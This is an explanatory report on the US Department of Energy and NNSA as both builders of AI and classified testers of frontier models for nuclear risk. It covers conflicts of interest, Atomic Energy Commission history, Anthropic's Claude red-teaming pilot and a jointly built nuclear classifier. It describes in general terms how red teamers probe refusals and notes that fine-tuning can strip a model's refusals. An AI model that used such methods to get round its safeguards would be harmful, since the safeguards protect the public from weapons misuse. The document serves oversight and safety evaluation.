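# The US Department of Energy as builder of AI systems and classified evaluator of frontier models

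## What the Department of Energy builds, what it tests, and why it does both

The US Department of Energy is the cabinet department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, funds a large part of its physics research, and runs energy programmes that range from oil reserves to power grids. It also builds and tests AI systems. Scientists at its laboratories build them on government supercomputers for civilian research and weapons work, and since November 2025 the department has led the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to build a national AI platform for science and security. Its nuclear security agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), tests whether frontier models would help somebody make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and private companies make nearly all of them. Much of NNSA's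 testing is classified evaluation, in which the questions, the answers or the results are secret and only people with security clearances take part.

The Department of Energy advertises both jobs on its *AI* page. The page opens with ways AI could speed up the design and manufacture of warheads, then describes how the department, through NNSA, leads "safety testing and systematic evaluations of frontier AI models" for the government.

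An agency that builds AI, buys AI and relies on AI companies for help may test their models too leniently, or may give one company an advantage over another. Procurement lawyers call this an organisational conflict of interest, meaning that a body's other work or income could bias its judgement or give it an unfair edge. The department's ancestor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. The department does the testing despite this risk because few people outside its laboratories know enough about nuclear weapons to do it. How serious the conflict is depends on who can give orders to whom, and on some unusual secrecy law.

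### The Secretary, the laboratories and the money

The Department of Energy's (2026) organisation chart, updated on August 3, shows the Secretary of Energy at the top, followed by a deputy and three under secretaries, for energy, science and nuclear security. Most of the AI building is done under the Under Secretary for Science. According to the department's *Leadership* page, that under secretary oversees the Office of Science, the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, and 13 of the department's 17 national laboratories. The Under Secretary for Nuclear Security is also the Administrator of NNSA, which oversees the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

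The government owns nearly all of the laboratories and hires contractors to run them, so most of the physicists and programmers who might build or test a model are not civil servants. Part of a contractor's income depends on an annual grade from its federal customer. According to NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), the agency awarded the company that runs Livermore 93 percent of the $20.4 million fee tied to delivering the nuclear weapons mission. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local campaign group, reviewed the same report in *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* and put the company's total fee at roughly $46.6 million, out of a possible $51.1 million. Weapons work therefore accounted for about two fifths of the fee the company could earn.

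For fiscal year 2027, the Office of Management and Budget asked Congress for $53.9 billion for the department, including $32.8 billion for NNSA, and described a $1.2 billion commitment to AI across the department. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists $27.44 billion of the NNSA request for the warhead stockpile and $2.39 billion for nonproliferation and nuclear counterterrorism, the account that covers the testing of AI models.

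The Department of Energy builds AI partly to help it maintain nuclear weapons without exploding them. The United States stopped testing warheads underground in the 1990s. Since then, according to the department's *Nuclear Security* page, its scientists have had to rely on simulations and experiments that involve no nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing warheads still work. The simulations need some of the largest computers in the world. To speed them up, engineers train an AI model, called a surrogate, on the outputs of a slow physics code until it can predict the result of a new run in a fraction of the time. NNSA uses surrogates to explore designs and to predict how existing weapons will age. The department's civilian work goes back further. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page dates its funding of the mathematics and computer science behind AI to the 1960s.

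### What "semi-autonomous" means

The department calls NNSA "a semi-autonomous agency", and this autonomy is set out in law. Congress created the agency in a 1999 defence act, and the rules on who may direct its staff are now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). Within the department, NNSA employees take orders only from the Administrator, the Administrator's designee inside NNSA, or the Secretary acting through the Administrator. Similarly, only NNSA employees and the Secretary may direct contractors' staff at NNSA's sites on the department's behalf.

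The Under Secretary for Science, who oversees the AI office and most of the laboratories, can ask a federal evaluator at NNSA or a physicist at Livermore to drop a test, hurry it or soften its findings, but has no authority to order them to do so.

Congress reinforced this by barring anyone from working in NNSA and the rest of the department at the same time, and by barring the government from paying a salary to anyone who does. The only exceptions are the Administrator, who is also an under secretary, and the head of the naval reactors programme. Outside a few cases specified elsewhere in the law, the Secretary also may not abolish or merge NNSA's offices or transfer functions out of it. The Secretary therefore could not move model testing into the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum by memo alone.

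These rules still leave gaps. The Secretary is in charge of both sides and could order the evaluators, through the Administrator, to give a particular answer. The rules also make an exception for intelligence work. While doing it, NNSA and contractor staff answer to the Secretary or to a delegate who need not belong to NNSA. This exception could matter here because the experts who study nuclear threats for NNSA also support the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether evaluating a commercial model would ever count as intelligence work.

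The chain-of-command rules do not stop a laboratory's contractor employees, including evaluators, from taking technical findings from authorised work to the department, the President or Congress. A Los Alamos scientist who thought managers had suppressed a result could tell a congressional committee without breaking these rules, provided the committee members and staff had the necessary clearances.

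The biggest limit is that the law separates NNSA from the rest of the Department of Energy but creates no separation within NNSA, which builds AI as well as testing it.

### The office that designs weapons and the office that tests models

The Administrator, Brandon Williams, oversees more than a dozen offices on NNSA's June 29 chart (NNSA, 2026), two of which are most relevant here.

David Beck heads the Office of Defense Programs, the weapons office. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the office is responsible for maintaining the stockpile, including the ability "to design, produce, and test" warheads, and for "directing, managing, and overseeing" the weapons factories and the three weapons laboratories.

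The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, under Wendin Smith, tests AI models, though most of its work has nothing to do with computers. According to the NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* page, it manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, the specialists who would search for a smuggled bomb, disable it, or trace its origin after an explosion. Its Office of Nuclear Threat Science studies improvised bombs, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, and weapons that a foreign state has lost. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which defends the budget request to Congress, names this group as NNSA's lead on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

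An emergency response office is a fairly natural place to test AI models, because its scientists already study what a terrorist group would need in order to build a bomb, which steps would defeat the group, and what knowledge would get it past them. An AI model is one more possible source of that knowledge. When the testing became public, Smith told Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that NNSA's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation."

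The testers' money comes from the nonproliferation account, but they do not belong to the Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, which is a third office with its own head. Smith lacks the standing of the heads of that office and Defense Programs, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The chart does not mark her post as such an appointment. The 2027 request would still raise funding for her programme, counterterrorism and counterproliferation, by $152 million, while the nonproliferation account as a whole would rise by about $23 million. Much of the programme's increase is for emergency equipment, training and forensics, and some is for assessing what AI tools could do for an adversary.

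Weapons designers and model testers therefore work in separate offices, with different heads and accounts, but their expertise is much harder to separate. In its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Department of Energy told Congress that its nonproliferation and counterterrorism missions draw on the skills behind the weapons programme. In the 2027 document, it added that Nuclear Threat Science maintains its knowledge through partnerships with the weapons design laboratories. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because anyone who can tell whether a bomb design would work could, almost by definition, work on bomb designs.

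The laboratories' roles also overlap. Argonne, near Chicago, is a science laboratory, yet the 2027 request would give it $4.4 million from the counterterrorism and counterproliferation programme. The division of duties inside NNSA has also changed over time. Until December 2023, the statute put the head of Defense Programs in charge of the assets for responding to nuclear incidents, which is the emergency team's work. Congress then removed that duty from the statute.

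### Why nuclear testing ends up in this department

AI companies test their models for many dangers and hire outside experts to test for more. Testing for nuclear weapons dangers is different because of a category of secret information called Restricted Data.

Restricted Data is classified automatically, whereas most other government secrets require an official to decide that they are classified. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and however they obtained it. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

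*AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, describes two cases from the 1970s. In 1976 an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 Howard Morland used interviews and published material to write an account of the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued, conceding that the science was in the public domain but arguing that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The judge, with some unease, granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

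A language model combines scattered public facts into an explanation, much as Morland did, but faster. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's output could well be Restricted Data even if all the facts in it were public, and that the weights of a freely downloadable model (the numbers that training produces, which hold the model's knowledge) might themselves be born secret. They argue by analogy, and their main precedent is a preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. The criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that the information will be used that way. But the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less took "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the article could do harm. AI companies have published warnings about nuclear misuse of their own products, and those warnings could be used against them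 in court.

In an ordinary safety test, a tester at an AI company who has no clearance might ask a model how to arrange the explosives in a nuclear bomb and get a long, confident reply. The reply may be textbook physics, nonsense, or correct about some detail that the government has kept secret for decades. The tester can look up the textbook physics, but to tell nonsense from a secret she needs the true answer, which is Restricted Data. Seeing it requires a Q clearance, the department's equivalent of Top Secret, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal rules. A weapons designer can't tell her that the reply is correct, because the confirmation would itself pass on the secret. A company without cleared staff therefore has no lawful way to find out whether its model has given away a weapons secret, and a company that collects and circulates the most alarming answers may be communicating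 Restricted Data.

The companies say much the same. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is the first company known to have gone to NNSA for such tests, wrote that the sensitivity of the subject makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, said in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that it is inherently difficult to determine whether frontier models could substantially increase nuclear risks. This difficulty may also have slowed research. The AI community has produced more guidance on biological weapons than on nuclear ones. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, suggests that this may be because people think they cannot get far without nuclear expertise and classified access.

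Companies may be too quick to assume that they cannot test for nuclear risk themselves. Much of that risk lies outside Restricted Data. For example, the layout of cameras, barriers and guards at a particular nuclear site is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the definition of Restricted Data does not cover it. A company can test for some of these risks on its own, and it can certainly test whether its model refuses an obvious request for a bomb design. If the model does not refuse, the company needs the government to grade the answer.

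### Builder, buyer, evaluator, regulator

People often run these four roles together, and the department has only three of them.

The Department of Energy is a builder when its own scientists make an AI system, such as a surrogate for a weapons simulation, and a buyer when it takes a company's finished model for its staff to use. A builder wants the project to succeed, while a buyer wants a product that is good, cheap and available next year, and so has reasons to stay on decent terms with the seller.

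The department evaluates AI models for at least two purposes. Its staff assess the models' scientific abilities because they would like to use capable ones in research. They also do adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers play the part of someone who wants to misuse the system. The same result can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. A model that is excellent at the physics of imploding metal would be good news for a weapons scientist who needs a better assistant, but it might seriously worry Nuclear Threat Science.

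The Department of Energy tests AI models by agreement with their makers and has no regulatory power over AI. Anthropic describes its work with NNSA as "voluntary public-private cooperation". A regulator can make binding rules, punish those who break them, and often refuse permission altogether. For example, nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If NNSA's experts found a model alarming, they could tell the company and warn the rest of the government, but they could not block its release.

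The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the other main civilian tester, is in a similar position. Cybersecurity Dive reported that its agreements with companies are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements". Some members of Congress want to go further in the nuclear case. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) covers a House bill that would make the largest developers submit their models for testing in the department's laboratories before release. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the law already required such testing. But an aide to its sponsor said that the aim was research and that guardrails would be discussed later.

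The Atomic Energy Act gives the government stronger powers. Zhang and Henderson explain that the Secretary of Energy can subpoena a developer if the department suspects its model of disclosing nuclear secrets, and that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law. A judge might conceivably halt a release that way, but the Attorney General would have to bring the case and win it. The department would supply evidence rather than act as a regulator.

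Biased evaluations can do harm even without a veto. A company can announce a clean result from the nation's nuclear weapons designers, and the public cannot check it. A lenient evaluation could do more damage than none, because people would rely on it.

### Five tests of separation

An evaluator needs some ties to the nuclear weapons world to know what to look for, so it would be unreasonable to demand complete separation. The practical question is which ties exist and whether they could bias a finding, and it breaks down into five smaller questions.

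1. Who commands the evaluators? A boss who can promote, reassign or overrule them can influence a result without ever editing a report. It helps to trace the chain upwards and see how soon it reaches someone who also has to deliver AI systems.
2. Who does the work? Separate offices mean little if the same scientists build a system in the spring and test its rivals in the autumn, or hope for their next job on the building side.
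3. Who pays? This covers the budget line and the contractor's fee. It also covers favours, such as free software or computing from a company whose model is under test.
4. Who can check the result? With a secret test, the issue is whether anyone else with clearance and the right knowledge can see the questions, rerun them and disagree.
5. Who can act on the result, or stop it? A finding may have the force to delay a release or a purchase, or it may only be advice. And somebody with a stake in building may be able to cancel the testing or keep the finding in a drawer.

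The fourth question has already come up elsewhere in AI policy. Executive Order 14409 set up a separate scheme of classified benchmarks for frontier models, and a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists criticises it for making one body both standard-setter and verifier, which leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. This criticism applies even if the evaluators act in good faith, because they still make mistakes and secrecy makes those mistakes last longer.

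The answers can differ within one organization, as an invented case shows. A port authority builds its own cranes and also inspects the cranes that private firms bring onto the docks. The inspectors report to a safety chief who has no part in crane building, and the city pays them from a fixed line in its budget. But only six people at the port understand cranes, and all six spend half the year working in its own crane workshop. No outside engineer may read their inspection reports. If they find a cracked boom, they can write to the crane's owner, who is free to ignore the letter. The port's director can call off any inspection that holds up a ship. This port passes on command and money but fails on staff, on checking and on the power to act or stop. Its inspectors may be honest, but dockworkers would still have trouble knowing how far to trust them.

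## What happened when one agency promoted and regulated nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission at first had a near-monopoly on atomic technology and worked mostly on weapons. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress allowed private companies to build reactors. It required the commission both to encourage them and to write and enforce rules protecting the public from radiation, while it continued to make bombs. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these functions "proved to be incompatible" inside a single agency. They were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulating, so they had some reason to be hard on its predecessor. But they also credit the old commission with careful work and describe some of the attacks on it as exaggerated.

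The commissioners were in a hurry because they feared that the Soviet Union would produce cheap nuclear electricity first, and because Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept threatening to make them build plants themselves if private companies did not. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, warned in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." The commissioners also cared about accidents, not least because a bad one could have ruined the industry. But they worried more about delays, which would embarrass them immediately, than about accidents, which seemed unlikely and probably preventable.

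### A reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was "insufficient information" to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The commission's own staff was more optimistic, because the utilities had promised to do further tests. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he had an invitation to the groundbreaking and intended to go.

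The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." The commission would show the panel's report to the Joint Committee only in confidence, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. The utilities built the reactor, Fermi 1, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

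After the permit dispute, the Joint Committee asked its staff whether Congress should split the agency. The staff advised against it, according to Walker and Wellock, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting qualified people. People now give much the same reason for leaving the testing of AI models for nuclear risks with the Department of Energy. In 1957 Congress instead gave the expert panel a basis in law, required publication of its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The commission opposed all three changes but accepted them because they were attached to an accident insurance bill it badly wanted.

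### Separate offices, one budget

The commission also took its own steps to separate regulation from development. In 1961 it moved its regulators out from under the general manager, who ran the development programmes, and placed them under a director who reported directly to the commissioners. Boards held hearings on licence applications. However, the commissioners still oversaw both regulation and development, and a history of the commission hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD describes them as the final review board for all licences.

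Money was a bigger weakness than the chain of command. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse began selling reactors several times larger than any in operation, and the regulators needed to know what would happen if a cooling pipe broke in one of them. Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat, and without replacement water the fuel can melt. Manufacturers proposed emergency core cooling systems to flood the reactor before that happened, but nobody had tested one on a large reactor.

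In 1963 engineers at the commission's test site in Idaho started LOFT, a project to break the cooling pipe of a small reactor on purpose. They expected to do it in the winter of 1968, but the first test with nuclear fuel didn't take place until December 1978.

Milton Shaw, the commission's head of reactor development, caused part of the delay. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024), he stopped construction when the project was about a tenth complete because he feared that unreliable parts would spoil the results. He also thought it wasteful to study the moment-by-moment course of an accident that good engineering would prevent. The regulators wanted the data but had no independent control of a research budget, so they could not order the work themselves. Meanwhile, the commission moved money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder, which its chairman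 called "a priority national goal."

Shaw's objections had some merit, as some of the regulators themselves doubted that a small reactor would reveal much about a big one. But he was responsible for delivering new reactors while also deciding how much anyone would find out about the dangers of the existing ones. The regulators were also overstretched. Between 1965 and 1970, their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent and their staff by about 50 percent.

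### Calvert Cliffs and the cooling hearings

The Idaho engineers did manage some smaller experiments. In late 1970 and early 1971 they heated a mock reactor core electrically, let the cooling water escape, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The result surprised the investigators, which cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how real systems would behave. It did not prove that real systems would fail, because the mock core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the plumbing was also different.

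The commission tried to keep the results secret, even from the Joint Committee, and in June 1971 it hurriedly issued interim rules for emergency cooling systems. Two of its own regulatory specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to license plants on that basis.

A month later the commission lost in court on a different question. The National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission's staff would write an environmental statement for each plant, but the commission had told its hearing boards to ignore the subject unless somebody raised it. Environmental groups challenged these rules in a case named after a plant then under construction in Maryland. The D.C. Circuit held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy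 Commission* (1971) that this "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act." The boards had to examine the statements even if no outsider objected, because independent review was "a crucial check on the staff's recommendations." The court also thought it unrealistic to expect that a member of the public would always have the information, energy and money to mount a challenge.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the commission to keep fighting the industry's political battles, and called the commission "a referee serving the public interest."

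In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began public hearings on emergency cooling, which took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) points out that the hearing board consisted of commission employees. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was hardly neutral, since it supplied the technical case for some sixty citizens' groups. Still, this was the first public hearing to let outsiders examine how the commission had made its safety policy. The outside experts on the reactor safeguards committee stayed away. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), their chairman, Siess, told Schlesinger that the committee's advice should reach the public only as written consensus reports, so nobody could question the members or find out which of them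 disagreed.

Scientists at the commission's own national laboratories openly shared some of the critics' doubts about the interim rules. In Idaho, where layoffs had been going on for some time, a belief spread that managers were getting rid of dissenters. Idaho National Laboratory records this as a belief rather than an established fact, and changes of contractor and programme also led to layoffs. Even so, an engineer who believed it would have hesitated to testify.

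Campaigners led by Ralph Nader asked the commission to shut 20 reactors or run them at lower power because of the critical testimony. The commission replied that only a "few" experts had reservations and that none of those cited supported such a drastic step. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), reasoning that if an agency had to shut reactors whenever a witness criticised its rules, it could never safely hold a hearing on whether to tighten them. That reasoning seems right. The final rule made only "small but important revisions" to the interim one, as Walker and Wellock put it, and the commission may have been roughly correct about the engineering. But it had hidden an awkward result while promoting the industry that the result threatened, and after that it did not persuade many people that it was right.

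### What Congress split, and what it left alone

By 1973 critics were comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but the final push to change it came from people who wanted more nuclear power. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster. Officials listed two major purposes in a file on the bill at the Ford Library. The first was to gather the government's scattered energy research into one place, and the second was to separate promotion from regulation.

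President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two agencies that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of commercial reactors and the rules for civilian nuclear materials. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development, nuclear weapons and naval reactors. It also kept the national laboratories and the Atomic Energy Commission's extensive technical staff, according to a Senate committee report on the bill at the Ford Library. In October 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy.

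The regulator now had its own leadership and research budget, but it still hired the national laboratories to do much of the research. It also missed warning signs despite its independence. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

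Congress left the government's own nuclear work largely outside this new system. With a few exceptions, the Department of Energy went on regulating the safety of its own reactors and weapons factories. Self-regulation did not prevent environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, the department's plant in Colorado for making the plutonium cores of warheads. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. The year before the raid, Congress had created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects and makes recommendations that the Secretary of Energy can reject.

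### How rival laboratories check each other's warheads

No outside regulator certifies that a warhead will work or that it won't go off by accident. The main check is the rivalry between two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The Atomic Energy Commission opened Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, after Edward Teller and other physicists complained that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb.

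Each weapons laboratory is responsible for particular warheads. Designers at the other laboratory have the clearances, computer codes and experimental data to rerun its calculations rather than just read them, and they take some professional pride in finding mistakes. Every year the laboratory directors report on whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether an underground nuclear test is needed to resolve any doubts. Teams of specialists look for flaws in the assessments. By law, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must then send the directors' reports to the President unchanged.

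Under that last rule, the Secretary can dispute a laboratory director's judgement in a covering letter but cannot quietly soften it. This gives technical findings some protection, even though everyone involved works for the same department or its contractors.

Review by a rival laboratory is better at catching errors than at questioning interests the laboratories share. Both design laboratories get most of their weapons money from the same office, and both stand to gain if the country decides it needs a new warhead. In 2007 NNSA chose a Livermore design over one from Los Alamos for a proposed replacement warhead. The competition was a reasonable way to find the better design, but it couldn't settle whether the United States should build either one. Congress decided that by refusing to fund the warhead. The laboratories also lost their best way to resolve disagreements when underground nuclear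 testing in Nevada ended in 1992.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

The Department of Energy's position resembles that of the old Atomic Energy Commission in several uncomfortable ways. The department has a mission to advance AI and a role in judging its dangers, and the laboratories that build the systems also supply the evaluators. It is working under the pressure of an international race. It also has to make uncertain judgements. The commission licensed reactors on "reasonable assurance" of safety, and a physicist who decides whether a chatbot's answer would really help a bomb-maker makes a similar judgement. The department does separate the two roles better in one respect, since NNSA's semi-autonomy keeps its staff out of the science side's chain of command.

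Unlike the commission, which licensed plants, the department does not license models, so companies have less reason to pressure it. But a utility needed the commission's approval to build a reactor, whereas an AI company can stop sending its models to the department. That gives the department a reason to avoid displeasing companies. Bills in Congress would remove this incentive by making testing compulsory, but they would also move the department closer to the commission's old position.

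The two agencies also promote different things. Congress told the commission to help the industry whose plants it licensed. The Department of Energy mostly wants AI for its own science and weapons work, and could in principle still get it from a company whose chatbot had done badly on an evaluation of nuclear risk. How much this reduces the conflict of interest depends on how few suppliers the department has and how much it needs them.

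A biased evaluator might exaggerate risks rather than overlook them. NNSA's counterterrorism office, which runs the tests, exists to deal with nuclear threats, and evidence of a new threat helps it ask Congress for money. The commission's regulators had no similar incentive, since a frightening result mostly brought them trouble. An alarmist evaluation could keep a useful model away from scientists, or hurt one company for a risk that its competitors' models share.

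Testing a model is much easier than testing a reactor. LOFT took 15 years, but a laboratory can ask a model the same questions thousands of times and have someone else grade the answers. This makes rival review practical. Livermore could grade a set of answers without seeing Los Alamos's grades, and the directors could report their disagreements under a rule like the one that protects the warhead assessments.

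The comparison is least reassuring on secrecy. The dispute over emergency cooling was mostly about unclassified engineering, so citizens' groups could hire physicists, read documents and cross-examine the commission's witnesses. The environmental groups in the *Calvert Cliffs* case could invoke a statute and challenge published rules. An outsider who suspects that a nuclear evaluation of an AI model was flawed may have no document to read and no licensing decision to challenge in court. Rival laboratories could catch a grading mistake, but they work for the same agency, and it is much less clear that they would object if the agency withheld the result.

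## How the nuclear security agency tested Claude and helped build a nuclear classifier

In late October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum that put the Department of Energy in charge of finding out whether AI models add to nuclear danger. Such a memorandum is an order to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that a later president can cancel. NNSA had already been testing one company's models for about six months. Biden made this kind of testing a standing government task and set out what it should involve.

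### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

The White House (2024) divided the testing of frontier models among three agencies. The AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would run voluntary unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for autonomous behavior. The National Security Agency would run classified tests of hacking ability. The institute would not test for nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE."

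The department, working mainly through NNSA, had three deadlines:

- Within 120 days it had to "seek to develop the capability" to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It would need computers that could run classified and unclassified tests, automated question sets that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red teamers, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models onto government machines.
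- Within 180 days it had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received it.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, it had to send the President an assessment that summarised each evaluation, recommended any corrective action, and judged whether the test methods were good enough.

The department was supposed to test models unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide what information a model could provide. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals. Anyone who stole a model's weights could do the same, so a tester who only counts refusals may badly underestimate the danger.

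Two of Biden's requirements gave people outside the department a chance to check its work. The department had to share results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing an evaluation, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and send the annual assessment to the White House. Neither requirement obliged it to publish anything. All three deadlines fell between February and July 2025, after Biden had left office.

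The same memorandum also gave the department facilities to build. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists the safety testing of frontier models alongside the design and construction of large facilities that would use frontier AI for research and intelligence analysis. Jill Hruby, who then ran NNSA, apparently saw no tension between evaluating AI and using it. She said the government had a responsibility to evaluate AI's potential impacts "and harness AI for nuclear and national security missions."

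President Trump cancelled the memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated and said that it had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces too dependent on single suppliers. In its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the Secretary of Energy to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission. The public text contains nothing about testing models for nuclear risk. Trump did tell the Secretary and others to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology from theft and copying, and these may include joint red-team exercises. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may include the task of testing models for nuclear risk.

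Public instructions still require the department to build AI but no longer require it to test AI for nuclear risk. NNSA can presumably continue testing without a presidential order, since it started without one. But the department no longer has to share its results with the Commerce Department within 30 days or tell the President each year whether its methods work, unless the annex restores those requirements.

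### A model in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic says that in April 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to work with NNSA and the national laboratories on evaluating a model. It first disclosed the work to the public through Axios that November. In a pilot due to run until February 2025, NNSA tested first Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Amazon Web Services, which already worked with Anthropic, helped prepare Claude for government use.

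NNSA's staff worked with Claude in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before. Questions typed into a public chatbot go to a company's servers, so a weapons scientist whose question contained Restricted Data would disclose a secret just by asking it. If the model runs on computers approved for classified information, cleared staff can ask what they like and compare the replies with what they know, without the company seeing the test.

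In this kind of red teaming, testers first check whether the model refuses. If it answers, they judge whether the answer is correct and then whether it would help anyone. The last judgement is probably the hardest. A correct explanation of fission is already in physics textbooks, and a hint that would save a trained engineer six months might be useless to someone who could not follow it. Experienced weapons scientists could reasonably disagree about such a hint, so it would help to know how many people graded the replies and how often they agreed.

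Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because of the subject's sensitivity. It has named the models and the agency, given the starting date, and said that NNSA's staff spent a year red teaming Claude before the two sides began work on safeguards. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public record does not show whether Claude 3 Sonnet did anything alarming, whether its successor was better or worse, or whether NNSA fine-tuned either model. The decision to build a safeguard afterwards is weak evidence that the testers found a problem, because they might have wanted one as a precaution anyway.

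Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so a good result for it would give little reassurance about the models Anthropic sells now. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that NNSA was continuing the evaluations, but did not say which later models the agency had tested.

The partnership may also have had a commercial side. A week before Anthropic announced the tests, it launched a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the company's work with NNSA as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, while Anthropic described it as an assessment of proliferation risk. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a year on a Top Secret system tests what a model might reveal and is also a good reference for a company that wants to sell to intelligence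 agencies. Anthropic does not say in its account who paid for the computers or the testers' time.

### Building the classifier

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is a program that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter.

NNSA could not share much of what it knew about the warning signs of a weapons project because that knowledge was classified, and Anthropic could not share users' conversations with Claude because it had to protect their privacy. They worked around these limits in four steps.

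1. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, meaning signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. The company's account does not describe the training.
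3. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, each with a known label. "Synthetic" here means that no user had written them.
4. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

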